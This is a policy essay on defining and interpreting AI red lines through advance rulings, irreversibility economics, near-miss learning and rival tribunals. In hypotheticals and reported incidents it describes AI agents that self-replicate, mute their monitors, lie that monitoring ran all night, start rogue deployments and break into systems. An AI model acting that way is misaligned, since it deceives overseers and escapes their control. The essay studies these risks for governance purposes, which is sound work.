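Amending the list also took only a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, and the result bound every member state, including any that had voted against it, which few treaties allow. But legislators could loosen the AI Act by the same procedure, including by removing an entry from article 5. The law that banned nudification apps also postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027.

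## Rulings before release for developers who are unsure

A company that can't find its case among the Commission's examples has to guess, and may learn the right answer only when an authority fines it. Several older fields of law let people ask for an advance ruling, in which an authority tells them before they act whether the act they describe would be lawful. Unlike a court's advisory opinion, an advance ruling deals with one applicant's facts.

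### Asking customs first

An importer of smartwatches may not know whether customs officers will treat them as watches or as communication devices, which can carry different duties. TFA Database's *Article 3*, the text of the relevant article of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, lets the importer find out before shipping anything:

1. The applicant describes the goods in writing and supplies all the necessary information.
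2. The authority answers within a period that it has published, or refuses and explains why. It may refuse if a court has already decided the question.
3. The answer binds the authority towards that applicant for a reasonable time. A country may choose to make it bind the applicant too.
4. The ruling lapses early if the law, the facts or the circumstances behind it change.

The authority can also revoke a ruling, with written reasons. It can do so retroactively only if the applicant's information was incomplete, incorrect, false or misleading. According to the World Customs Organization's *Advance Rulings*, the main purpose is to give traders certainty, so that they can make decisions based on a legally binding answer. Weerth (2018), in *Advance rulings and binding pre-entry tariff classification according to Article 3 TFA*, counted 72 countries that offered such rulings on tariff classes.

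Three American systems give applicants different kinds of answers. In a private letter ruling, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies tax law to a deal that a taxpayer has described. In a no-action letter, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, tell a company that they would not recommend enforcement against its plan. An exporter can ask the Commerce Department to classify a product, and the department replies with a control number that determines which export restrictions apply.

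| | Whom it binds | Published? | Can others rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs ruling | The authority, towards the applicant | Countries must try to publish what would interest others, minus trade secrets | The agreement gives them no right to |
| Tax letter ruling | The IRS, towards that taxpayer, if the facts were accurate | Yes, without names | No, and they may not cite it as precedent |
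| No-action letter | Nobody, formally | Yes | Not formally, but many do |
| Export classification | In practice the department, for that product, until it reclassifies | Generally no | No |

An export classification also gives limited protection. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department can confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence. It did this to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A classification request would have given Anthropic little warning, because the department had dropped its planned control number for model weights a year earlier.

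### Case law without a breach

No-action letters can create something close to law even though they bind nobody. In 1988 SEC staff told a finance company owned by Exxon that investors who had bought its securities privately could swap them for registered ones and resell those freely. Letters in 1991 and 1993 clarified the limits, including for brokers. The three letters let companies learn where the line was without anyone having to break the law. Bond issuers have relied on them ever since and cite them in their prospectuses.

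Such a series of rulings also avoids some of Schauer's worries about first cases, since there is no victim or disaster to distort the judgment. But it is biased towards approvals, because applicants' lawyers choose favourable facts and applicants often withdraw a request when they expect a refusal. An AI authority should therefore publish both its refusals and the withdrawn questions, with names removed. Otherwise the series will make the red line look more permissive than it is.

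If the authority keeps its rulings secret, only the applicants and their advisers learn from them. American tax rulings worked like this until 1976, when Congress required the IRS to publish them. Large law firms had built up private collections of rulings from the many requests they handled, while a taxpayer with a small-town lawyer couldn't know what the IRS had told others. Outsiders also couldn't tell if two companies with the same facts got different answers.

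### What an AI developer can ask for

In a regulatory sandbox under the EU's AI Act, a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time. If it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority may not fine it for breaching the Act during the test. The company leaves with a report that other regulators should view favourably but don't have to follow, so it still has no binding reading of the law. The report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree.

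Most of this is not yet in place. Each EU country was supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the law that banned nudification apps postponed the deadline, and the European Parliament's current timeline gives 2 August 2027. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the Commission's AI Office may set up an EU-wide sandbox, in which smaller companies would have priority over the largest developers.

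The EU is also encouraging sandboxes for new products in general. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's non-binding September proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed on common principles that allow sandboxes to include temporary exemptions from legal requirements. Such exemptions may be suitable for a delivery drone, but red lines are not supposed to allow them.

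The United States has the closest thing to an advance ruling for frontier models. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order rules out using this process as a licensing requirement. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not hold the government to a favourable answer.

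In practice the government has more control than the order implies. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could regard such requests as voluntary. This is probably right, but developers don't get the main benefit of a licence, which is a commitment from the government.

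The process also repeats the problem with secret tax rulings. The White House completed its framework on 1 August and showed it to selected companies, but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for it to be published. It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

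Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release too, but it is not a regulator and doesn't rule on whether a model is lawful. As of early December 2026, no government's testing appears to give a frontier developer a binding answer before release.

### Forty servers and no internet

Suppose a treaty adopts the scientists' line on replication and bans any AI system that can copy itself without express human approval and help. A developer builds a test network of 40 servers with no outside connection. When staff tell its new model to copy itself to another server, it succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts. In another 50 runs, nobody mentions copying, and the model never tries it. Has the developer broken the ban?

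Read literally, the ban covers an ability, and the developer has just proved that its model has it. The same steps would work if nobody had approved them. But a company that had skipped the test would have no such evidence against it, so a simple yes would teach developers not to look. The developer in this example asks for a ruling, and it should have to disclose:

- the exact version of the model, with the tools and permissions it had;
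- a plan of the network, including anything that could connect it to the outside;
- the instructions and logs for every run, including runs that the developer stopped or left out of its results;
- how staff found and deleted the copies;
- who will get the model next, and whether they will be able to retrain it.

A narrow ruling would allow this version to keep copying itself on this network for six months, because staff order each copy and supply the servers. Staff would have to delete the copies after each test and report any copy nobody ordered within a day of finding it. The ruling would not decide whether the developer may release the model or whether the same test would be lawful on a network with internet access.

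The authority has good reason not to go further. If the runs are independent and a model copies itself unprompted with probability p, the chance of seeing no such copy in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 clean runs, p is about 5.8 per cent, so at the usual level of confidence the model could still be copying itself unprompted in one run out of 20. Bringing p down to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs, and even those would provide little evidence about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

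Two months later, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) to make it better at managing servers. The model now copies itself in 40 of 50 attempts. Under the customs rule, the ruling lapses because the facts have changed. That seems right in this case, but developers adjust their models constantly, and a ruling that lapsed with every adjustment would be useless within days.

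The ruling should therefore specify which changes count. It might require the developer to repeat both sets of runs after any further training, and to stop and ask again if the model succeeds in more than 20 of the 50 ordered attempts or makes a single copy that nobody ordered. It should also cover new tools, since a model with unchanged weights may copy itself more easily once it has a password. A limit on training compute alone would miss many of these changes. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that fine-tuning can alter a model's abilities without pushing it over such a limit, and wants reviewers to look for material changes after training.

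A customer that fine-tunes the model can't rely on the developer's ruling and would need its own. It could at least learn what to submit from the developer's published ruling.

### Who would ask, and with what evidence

The developers most likely to ask for a ruling are the cautious ones, who are least likely to cross the line anyway. A treaty could require a request for any model that shows some ability to copy itself, as the MIRI draft requires approval for mid-sized training runs. Or it could keep requests voluntary but require a developer that didn't ask to prove afterwards that it had stayed within the line. Publishing the rulings also helps with reckless companies, which could no longer claim that the rule was unclear.

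Requiring developers to request a ruling before release amounts to licensing, which would cause legal trouble in the United States if courts treat models as protected speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that even then, the procedure of an approval system would give developers enough legal protection. That depends on the procedure, and the secret review of 2026 would be unlikely to provide enough.

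Applicants also supply most of the evidence. Penalties for false statements help deter lying, but they do not help when a developer has run the wrong tests. The authority therefore needs access to the model and outside experts who can repeat the tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the American system for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models and that the government make the final decision. It concedes that this would take more time and resources.

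The customs rule on revocation needs one change for AI. "Incorrect" information includes honest mistakes, so a developer that tested carefully but missed something could lose its protection back to the first day. An honest mistake should end the ruling at once, but the developer should not be penalized for what it did before then. A developer that hid failed test runs should lose its protection from the first day.

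### Waiting for an answer, or hiding behind one

A competitor may release its model while a developer waits for review. This worry shaped the American order. The Next Web reported that an earlier draft required a 90-day review, and that Trump cancelled its signing because it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The final version has a voluntary 30-day review.

De Mooy would set a maximum review period and let the developer release the model if the government hasn't decided by then. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give written reasons, and the developer could appeal. Most of this would work for a red line too, but automatic release would not, since a self-replicating model could become legal just because officials had a backlog. If the deadline passed, the ban should stay in force and a senior panel should take the case, with perhaps a week to decide.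 Meanwhile, the developer could continue its isolated tests. Rivals in other countries are harder to deal with, and the treaty would need the same deadlines everywhere.

Approval can also make a bad decision harder to reverse. Once the authority approves a model, its officials have a reason to defend the decision, and the developer will cite it to anyone who complains. The ruling should therefore protect the developer from penalties for what it described, but never from an order to stop. People harmed by the model should still be able to sue, as they can under the AI Act when a sandbox test harms them. Renewals should be handled by officials who did not make the original ruling.

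Asking for a ruling early also helps, because the regulator may be tempted to be lenient once a developer has spent money on a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes an approval system in which developers would have to make the case for releasing a model before they started developing it. They couldn't supply the results of 50 runs at that stage, so the first ruling could cover only the plan, and a second could follow before release.

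## First breaches that cannot be undone

Advance rulings help only the developers who ask for them. An interpretive body usually learns of other developers' mistakes after a breach, and it improves by ruling on more breaches. This is tolerable in trade law, where a court that misjudges one import duty can do better in a later case. But if an AI agent permanently escapes human control in its first serious breach of a red line, there may be no later case, and perhaps no one able to rule on one.

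### Keeping the forest for a year

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out part of this argument in 1974. They imagined officials who must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging, and who don't yet know what each choice is worth. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) uses their example to explain why it can be worth paying to wait.

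Suppose, using invented numbers, that logging a forest is worth 100, and that leaving it standing will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal chances, so 90 on average. Officials who have to decide today should log. If they can learn the standing forest's value by waiting a year, they will keep it if it is worth 140 and log it if it is worth 40, for an average of 120. Waiting is therefore worth up to 20 more than logging now.

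Economists call this quasi-option value, and the OECD also credits it to Claude Henry, who published in 1974 as well. It exists only if the future is uncertain, one choice is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) applies the idea to law. It recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later if they don't yet know how large or likely the harm is.

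The word "wait" is confusing for AI because waiting for cases before defining a red line lets developers carry on, which corresponds to logging the forest. An early ban that governments can lift later corresponds to leaving the trees alone. Sunstein calls this approach "act, then learn", as opposed to "wait and learn".

Sunstein also describes narrow court rulings as buying an option, because judges keep their freedom to decide later cases while everyone else puts up with the uncertainty. A tribunal that ruled narrowly on the overnight agent would likewise remain free to choose any rule for power grids, but its ruling would not stop an agent from damaging one in the meantime.

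Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the forest's value would arrive with time, whether or not anyone logged. Precedent, however, depends on people doing the risky thing. If officials could learn the forest's value only by cutting it down, waiting a year would teach them nothing, but they could still cut a few trees first. An early AI ban should likewise allow safety research and small, isolated trials, or governments will know no more when they review the ban than when they adopted it.

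### A break-even probability

A simple test shows when an early line is worth having. Waiting for cases saves B, the cost of an early line that turns out to be in the wrong place, such as useful products that nobody may sell. But with probability q, the first breach happens during the wait and causes an irreversible loss L. If an early line would prevent a share e of such breaches, it pays when

e·q·L > B

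Suppose that B is 5, L is 1,000 and an early line would prevent half of the breaches. The break-even probability is 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1 per cent. An early line pays if the chance of disaster during the wait is higher than that. The result depends heavily on e:

| Share of breaches prevented (e) | Break-even probability (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% |

If the share e is below 0.5 per cent, the early line isn't worth drawing even if disaster is certain. A low e is quite possible, because a country with a large AI industry might stay out of the treaty, a developer might hide its work, or the drafters might ban self-replication when the real danger was an agent that muted its monitor. e could even be negative if a ban moved research to less careful developers.

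L causes a different problem, because many people think human extinction would be so bad that no finite number could represent it. If L is a billion, the break-even probability in the example falls to one in 100 million. If L is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, so almost any ban would pass, including a ban on spreadsheets if somebody could describe a conceivable way for them to cause extinction.

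The same reasoning would forbid the ban itself. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strongest form of precaution "literally paralyzing" because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A ban on advanced AI might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. Sunstein's 2008 paper gives the example of a country that cuts fossil fuel use and relies more on nuclear power, which carries its own irreversible risks. The money companies spend complying with a regulation is often unrecoverable too.

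So L has to be finite, however large, and governments should state the figure they use. Where the same catastrophe is possible with or without the ban, they can leave L out and compare the probabilities. A ban that cuts the risk at home by one percentage point and raises it abroad by half a point is still worth having if its other drawbacks are small. The International Court of Justice's phrase from the climate opinion, "plausible indications", would also be a sensible minimum for q, and it would exclude the spreadsheet example.

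Estimating q is harder, and I suspect most disagreements about early bans come down to it.

A clean record is weak evidence that a disaster is unlikely. At 95 per cent confidence, ten years without one rule out only a yearly risk above about 26 per cent, and it would take about 300 clean years to get that figure below 1 per cent. Both figures assume that the risk is the same every year, which is plainly false of AI. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove more generally that nobody can learn the probability of rare events that haven't happened yet without assuming something about how the probabilities are distributed. Any estimate of such a probability therefore has to rest on an argument about how the breach would come about, and people who don't accept that argument will reject the ban.

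### Which lines can wait for cases

Every loss is irreversible in a sense, since, as Sunstein points out, someone who plays tennis this afternoon will never get the afternoon back. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, because most environmental damage can be reversed at some price. For a red line, it is more useful to ask whether courts and governments could still prevent a second breach after seeing the first.

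| Red line | After the first breach | Could later decisions prevent the next? |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | The authority can delete the scores and compensate people | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes | The victim may never get every copy removed | Yes |
| Cyberattacks on a power grid | Engineers can restore the power, but some people may have died | Usually |
| Autonomous weapons | People have died, and the fighting may have spread | Usually |
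| Self-replication | Staff can delete copies on an isolated network, but perhaps not on the open internet | It depends where the copies are |
| Help with an engineered pandemic | Nobody can recall the pathogen | Probably, after enormous loss of life |
| Loss of control | People may be unable to stop the system | Perhaps not |

A victim of deepfakes could fairly object to deepfakes being near the top of this table. Sunstein recognises a second kind of irreversibility, in which people lose something that no payment can replace, and sexual images of a real person that keep circulating seem to qualify. That is a good reason for a strict ban but a weaker reason to settle every detail in advance, because a court that gets the first case wrong can still protect the next victim.

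Pandemics and loss of control differ in a similar way. After an engineered pandemic, the surviving governments could learn from the disaster and write a much better definition of illegal help with biological weapons, though millions of people might have died first. After a complete loss of control, governments might be unable to learn from it or enforce any definition. In both cases, L is large enough to justify drawing a line early, even at a fairly low q.

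To justify a red line set in advance, a harm should be serious as well as irreversible. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein says, but it doesn't call for a special legal principle. American courts take the same view of preliminary injunctions, which stop someone from acting before the trial is over. The applicant has to show that the harm would be both irreparable and serious.

Penalties also work less well towards the bottom of the table. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that liability, fines and even prison cannot deter behaviour that leads to irreversible loss of control. This is slightly too strong, since a fine for careless monitoring might deter a developer long before any disaster, though nobody could collect a fine afterwards. The essay's model is nuclear power, where an operator must show that a serious failure is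 extraordinarily unlikely before starting the plant. This requirement applies even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that safe.

### A crossing that nobody notices

Some advocates of red lines expect no major warning before people lose control of AI, and think people could pass the point of no return without realising it.

A tribunal can't rule on a breach that nobody has found, and AI agents may be able to conceal one. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. A few hidden agents would still be far from a takeover.

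A first breach can also become irreversible through gradual dependence. A company might let agents maintain their own monitoring software because its engineers are too slow. Hospitals and banks then come to rely on those agents, and after a few years nobody can switch them off without causing great harm. Every step looks reasonable at the time, and a judge would later struggle to identify even the year of the first breach.

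The claim is hard to test against history because any list of known breaches leaves out the unnoticed ones. A sceptic could reply that large systems leave traces, such as electricity use and logs, and that developers did find the serious incidents of 2026. But OpenAI traced its agent's June break-in at the Australian Medicare portal only after reviewing billions of runs, and a more dangerous agent could have done a lot of harm in that time.

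If the claim is right, a ban on "loss of control" takes effect too late. Drafters would have to ban an earlier step that leaves a record, such as giving an agent permission to change its monitor's settings. That ban would also cover many harmless agents, so B would rise.

### Learning from what almost happened

Defenders of case law can reply that an interpretive body can learn without a catastrophe. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) describe how organisations learn about rare events by examining the few that occur in much more detail and by simulating experience they haven't had. They warn that neither strategy guarantees valid knowledge, or even the organisation's survival.

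Lesser breaches suit the first strategy. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. An investigation like that can show which barrier failed and whether "control" should cover agents that help one another. It can't show that a stronger model would fail in the same way, or what would happen if nobody could stop the agents.

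Aviation has the most experience of studying near accidents. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the American system for reporting them, which NASA manages and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for. Pilots report voluntarily and in confidence. A pilot who reports a possible infraction may still face FAA action but won't have a licence suspended for it. The system excludes accidents and deliberate violations. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, look for patterns in the reports and ask what could have happened.

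Aviation incident reports once revealed a fatal mistake in a rule on following distance. Skilled pilots were almost losing control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The analysts could only recommend changes, and the warning didn't reach the right people at the FAA, which took no corrective action until there had been several accidents. An AI reporting system would need a direct route to somebody who can tighten a limit, because the first accident under a treaty on loss of control may be irreversible.

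People can also learn the wrong lesson from near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) starts from decades of research finding that success often bred complacency. *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (Claims Journal, 2015) describes a Boeing 737 that ended up near a petrol station after a steep, fast landing on a fairly short runway. The same risky approach had worked before. Similarly, an engineer or a tribunal that has seen ten harmless gaps in monitoring may decide that gaps are safe. Judging each gap by what the agent could have done during it would reduce this danger, though people will disagree about what was possible.

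A failed attempt can still bring a real defendant to court. If someone asks a model for help growing a dangerous virus and the model refuses, a judge can decide whether the request broke the law. Because the model refused, though, the judge can't learn whether its help would have worked. The police also probably catch careless people more often than competent ones.

Tests can go further for some red lines than for others. A developer can let a model copy itself on an isolated network and ask for a ruling on the result. For biological weapons, staff can test individual steps, such as whether a model corrects a novice's laboratory mistakes, but no responsible person would test the whole process through to releasing a virus.

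Only hypothetical cases can cover the catastrophe itself. Before adopting a treaty, governments could give the same twenty invented incidents to two panels of judges and engineers. If the panels disagreed about an agent in a power grid, the drafters would know which vague words to fix. If they agreed, both could still be wrong. March and colleagues treat agreeing on an interpretation and interpreting correctly as separate aims. Hypothetical cases are also bad at revealing dangers that nobody has imagined.

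### Thirty months and a dozen models

Learning from near misses also has to be fast enough. Within weeks of the Moscow theatre siege, the Arms Control Association's *Russia Uses Opiate-Based Gas on Militants* (2002) reported concerns that the gas might have violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty's members took 19 years to answer. A lack of facts can't explain most of that delay, because the health minister named the drug four days after the raid. Even the last stages were slow. The scientific board's report dates from April 2018. According to the OPCW decision, the Executive Council recommended the new reading in March 2021, and the conference adopted it almost nine months later.

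The International Court of Justice was quicker on the right to strike. It gave its opinion just over 30 months after the referral, according to the dates in ELW Network's *ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026). But the referral followed 11 years of failed internal talks, according to Leiden Law Blog, and UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reported that the ILO's Governing Body would not consider the follow-up until November.

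AI changed a great deal during those 30 months. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year after an update in early 2026. By October, METR's own fit gave a doubling time of 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), or about sevenfold growth a year. At that rate, the horizon grew about 140-fold between the referral and the opinion, though the statistical uncertainty in the doubling time allows anything from about 60-fold to 470-fold.

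These figures are rough. Metavert reports that at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, which inflates the results for the best models. The newest models have no figure, and METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases because of limited capacity. The time between releases is a simpler comparison. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a dozen models would come out while a court considered one question.

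Some questions change little over time. Whether the police may use an opioid aerosol was much the same question in 2021 as in 2002, and whether a person can still stop an AI agent might remain relevant through a dozen new models. A ruling on how many minutes an agent may run without a monitor would probably become outdated sooner.

Slowness affects the break-even test only if the danger is growing. If the yearly cost of an early line and the yearly risk both stayed constant, their totals would grow in proportion, and a longer wait would not change the comparison. Suppose the line costs 2 a year, while the risk is 0.2 per cent in the first year and doubles every year. With L at 1,000 and e at 0.5 as before, the line breaks even after 30 months, when it has cost 5 and the cumulative risk has reached 1 per cent. If the interpretive body takes five years, the line costs 10 and prevents an expected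 loss of 31.

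## Several bodies interpreting the same line

The break-even test assumed a single interpretive body, however slow. AI has no such body and probably won't get one soon. Company officials, outside evaluators, state regulators, the EU and perhaps an international court may all have to decide whether the same agent escaped human control, and none of them can overrule the rest. Courts have disagreed for decades about what "control" means when deciding whether a government is responsible for an armed group.

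### Effective control and overall control

In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) set a strict test for when a sponsor is responsible for such a group's crimes. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. Providing money and weapons did not meet that test, so the Court did not hold the United States responsible for those crimes.

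Thirteen years later the ICTY (1999), the UN tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, refused to follow this test. It was trying Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, and some of the charges applied only if the war was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The appeal judges held that "overall control" of an organised group with a chain of command was enough. The state had to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as finance or equip it, but it did not have to order any particular crime. For a lone individual, the judges still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards.

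They reasoned that governments should not escape responsibility by using outsiders to do their work, and that an organised army seldom needs an order for each crime. Earlier tribunals had also been less strict than the Court. One had held Mexico responsible for a killing by an irregular guard without asking whether anybody had ordered it. In a later case, the judges acknowledged that their test was less rigorous and argued that it protected civilians better, according to *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, a digest by the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT.

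Bosnia then asked the International Court of Justice (2007) to apply overall control in its case against Serbia over the Srebrenica massacres. The Court refused, pointing out that the tribunal tried individuals and had no need to rule on the responsibility of states. It said overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but stretched the connection between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Bosnia had to show that Serbia had ordered or effectively controlled the massacres themselves, and it could not. The Court held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the genocide.

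The disagreement continued inside the International Court of Justice, whose vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, preferred overall control for crimes that a state and an armed group commit with a common purpose. Antonio Cassese, one of the *Tadić* judges, defended that test in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. The Court was right that two legal questions can need two tests, but it relied on its own earlier rulings and did not answer the tribunal's examples from practice. Since then, courts have largely used the tests for different questions. The International Criminal Court uses overall control to classify wars, and the International Court of Justice still requires effective control for state responsibility.

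A developer could exploit a similar split over the overnight agent. The developer chose the agent's task, tools and permissions, but nobody told the agent to switch off its monitor. The developer could argue before the body enforcing the red line that it had overall control, so the agent never escaped. It could also argue in a damages case that it lacked effective control during those ten minutes. Both arguments could succeed if neither the body nor the court has to follow the other's interpretation.

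### A nuclear plant and four tribunals

Courts that try to avoid contradicting each other may end up deciding nothing. In 2001 Britain was about to open a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make nuclear fuel from plutonium and uranium. Ireland objected and began two arbitrations. The smaller one, described in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, was about information that Britain had removed from two consultants' reports on the plant's economics. Ireland lost that case in July 2003.

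Ireland brought its main claim, about radioactive discharges, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. While the parties set up an arbitral tribunal, Ireland asked the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg to stop the plant from opening. edie's *Ireland fails in attempt to prevent Sellafield MOX plant opening* reports that the judges did not think the matter urgent enough but told both countries to exchange information about the risks.

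Five days before their hearings in June 2003, the arbitrators learned that the European Commission was considering its own legal action. Ireland and Britain both belonged to the European Community, and its court might have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes between members. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case* (2003), the arbitrators suspended the case out of "mutual respect and comity" between courts, and because two conflicting decisions would help no one.

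The Commission sued Ireland, and in May 2006 the European court held that Ireland had broken Community law by going to arbitration. Ireland withdrew its claim the following year. By then, more than five years after Ireland began the case, the plant had opened and nobody had ruled on whether the discharges were lawful.

The arbitrators kept their power to order interim measures during the suspension, and an AI tribunal should do the same. But the power is useful only if the tribunal uses it, and Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the arbitrators refused to halt production and recommended closer communication instead.

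### Whether rival readings improve the law

International lawyers call this problem fragmentation. The standard study is the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), which offers techniques for dealing with rules that conflict:

- read rules on the same issue as compatible, as far as possible;
- usually prefer a specific rule to a general one;
- prefer a later treaty to an earlier one, mainly if both belong to the same field;
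- if two treaties still conflict, negotiate first.

Suppose an AI treaty requires developers to keep complete logs, while a privacy treaty limits how long they may keep personal data. A court could reconcile the two by requiring developers to keep the logs but remove the names. The techniques help less when two bodies disagree about what "control" means. The Commission deliberately did not address which institution ranks above which, and thought the institutions themselves could best deal with that.

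The Commission was also fairly relaxed about fragmentation. It argued that specialised bodies depart from general law because they have different aims, and that such departures are not legal mistakes. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect several overlapping institutions for AI, with none in charge of the others, and think this could let regulation adapt as the technology changes. They also warn of gaps, incoherence and forum shopping, in which governments choose whichever institution suits them. One delegate told the United Nations in 2006 that the dangers of fragmentation probably outweighed its benefits.

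The argument over armed groups supports both sides. In response to the *Tadić* ruling, the International Court of Justice defended a test that it had barely explained in 1986. Lawyers now understand both tests better, but this took 21 years. Rival readings of a ban on social scoring could be just as instructive, but a lenient reading of a red line on loss of control might allow irreversible damage before anyone had compared it with a stricter one.

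### Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two different ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

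In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. No joint text adopted either wording, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

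| Event | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | "Always under human control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An army's AI reroutes fuel trucks and nobody checks | Breach | No breach | Depends on whether someone could step in |
| An officer approves a large attack, then drones pick targets for six hours and nobody can recall them | Unclear, since a human was involved at the start | Probably a breach | Breach |
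| A company's coding agent mutes its monitor | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly a breach |

Each government could therefore sincerely accuse the other of breaking the agreement. The two leaders will meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least agree on a single wording.

### One night, four verdicts

Domestic bodies may disagree just as much. Suppose that after the ten-minute gap in monitoring, the overnight agent reports that the monitor ran all night. The developer offers the model in California and the EU. Under the developer's own framework, an agent counts as out of control only after an hour without a monitor.

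| Who decides | The question | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Did the gap last more than an hour? | No loss of control |
| An outside evaluator | What could the agent have hidden during the gap? | A warning, with no legal effect |
| California's authorities | Did the agent deceive its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk? | Probably no duty to report |
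| The EU's AI Office | Did the developer properly assess and reduce the risk of losing control? | Possibly a breach by the developer |

The agent's false report strengthens the case for reporting the incident in California. But the company's lawyer could argue that the agent lied only after the gap, so it did not use the lie to get around the monitor, and that an agent tidying test files poses no risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a risk that developers should assess before anyone is hurt, so the AI Office could object to the company's precautions even though the incident did no harm.

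All four bodies could be right, because they are answering different questions. The public will probably hear only that one found a loss of control and another did not.

A sensible developer would keep logs that satisfy the strictest of the four bodies, since one logging system is cheaper than several. But its lawyers would tell engineers not to write "deceived" in internal messages, because California might treat the word as an admission, and in public the company would quote whichever finding was most favourable. It might also run its riskiest agents on models it had not released in the EU.

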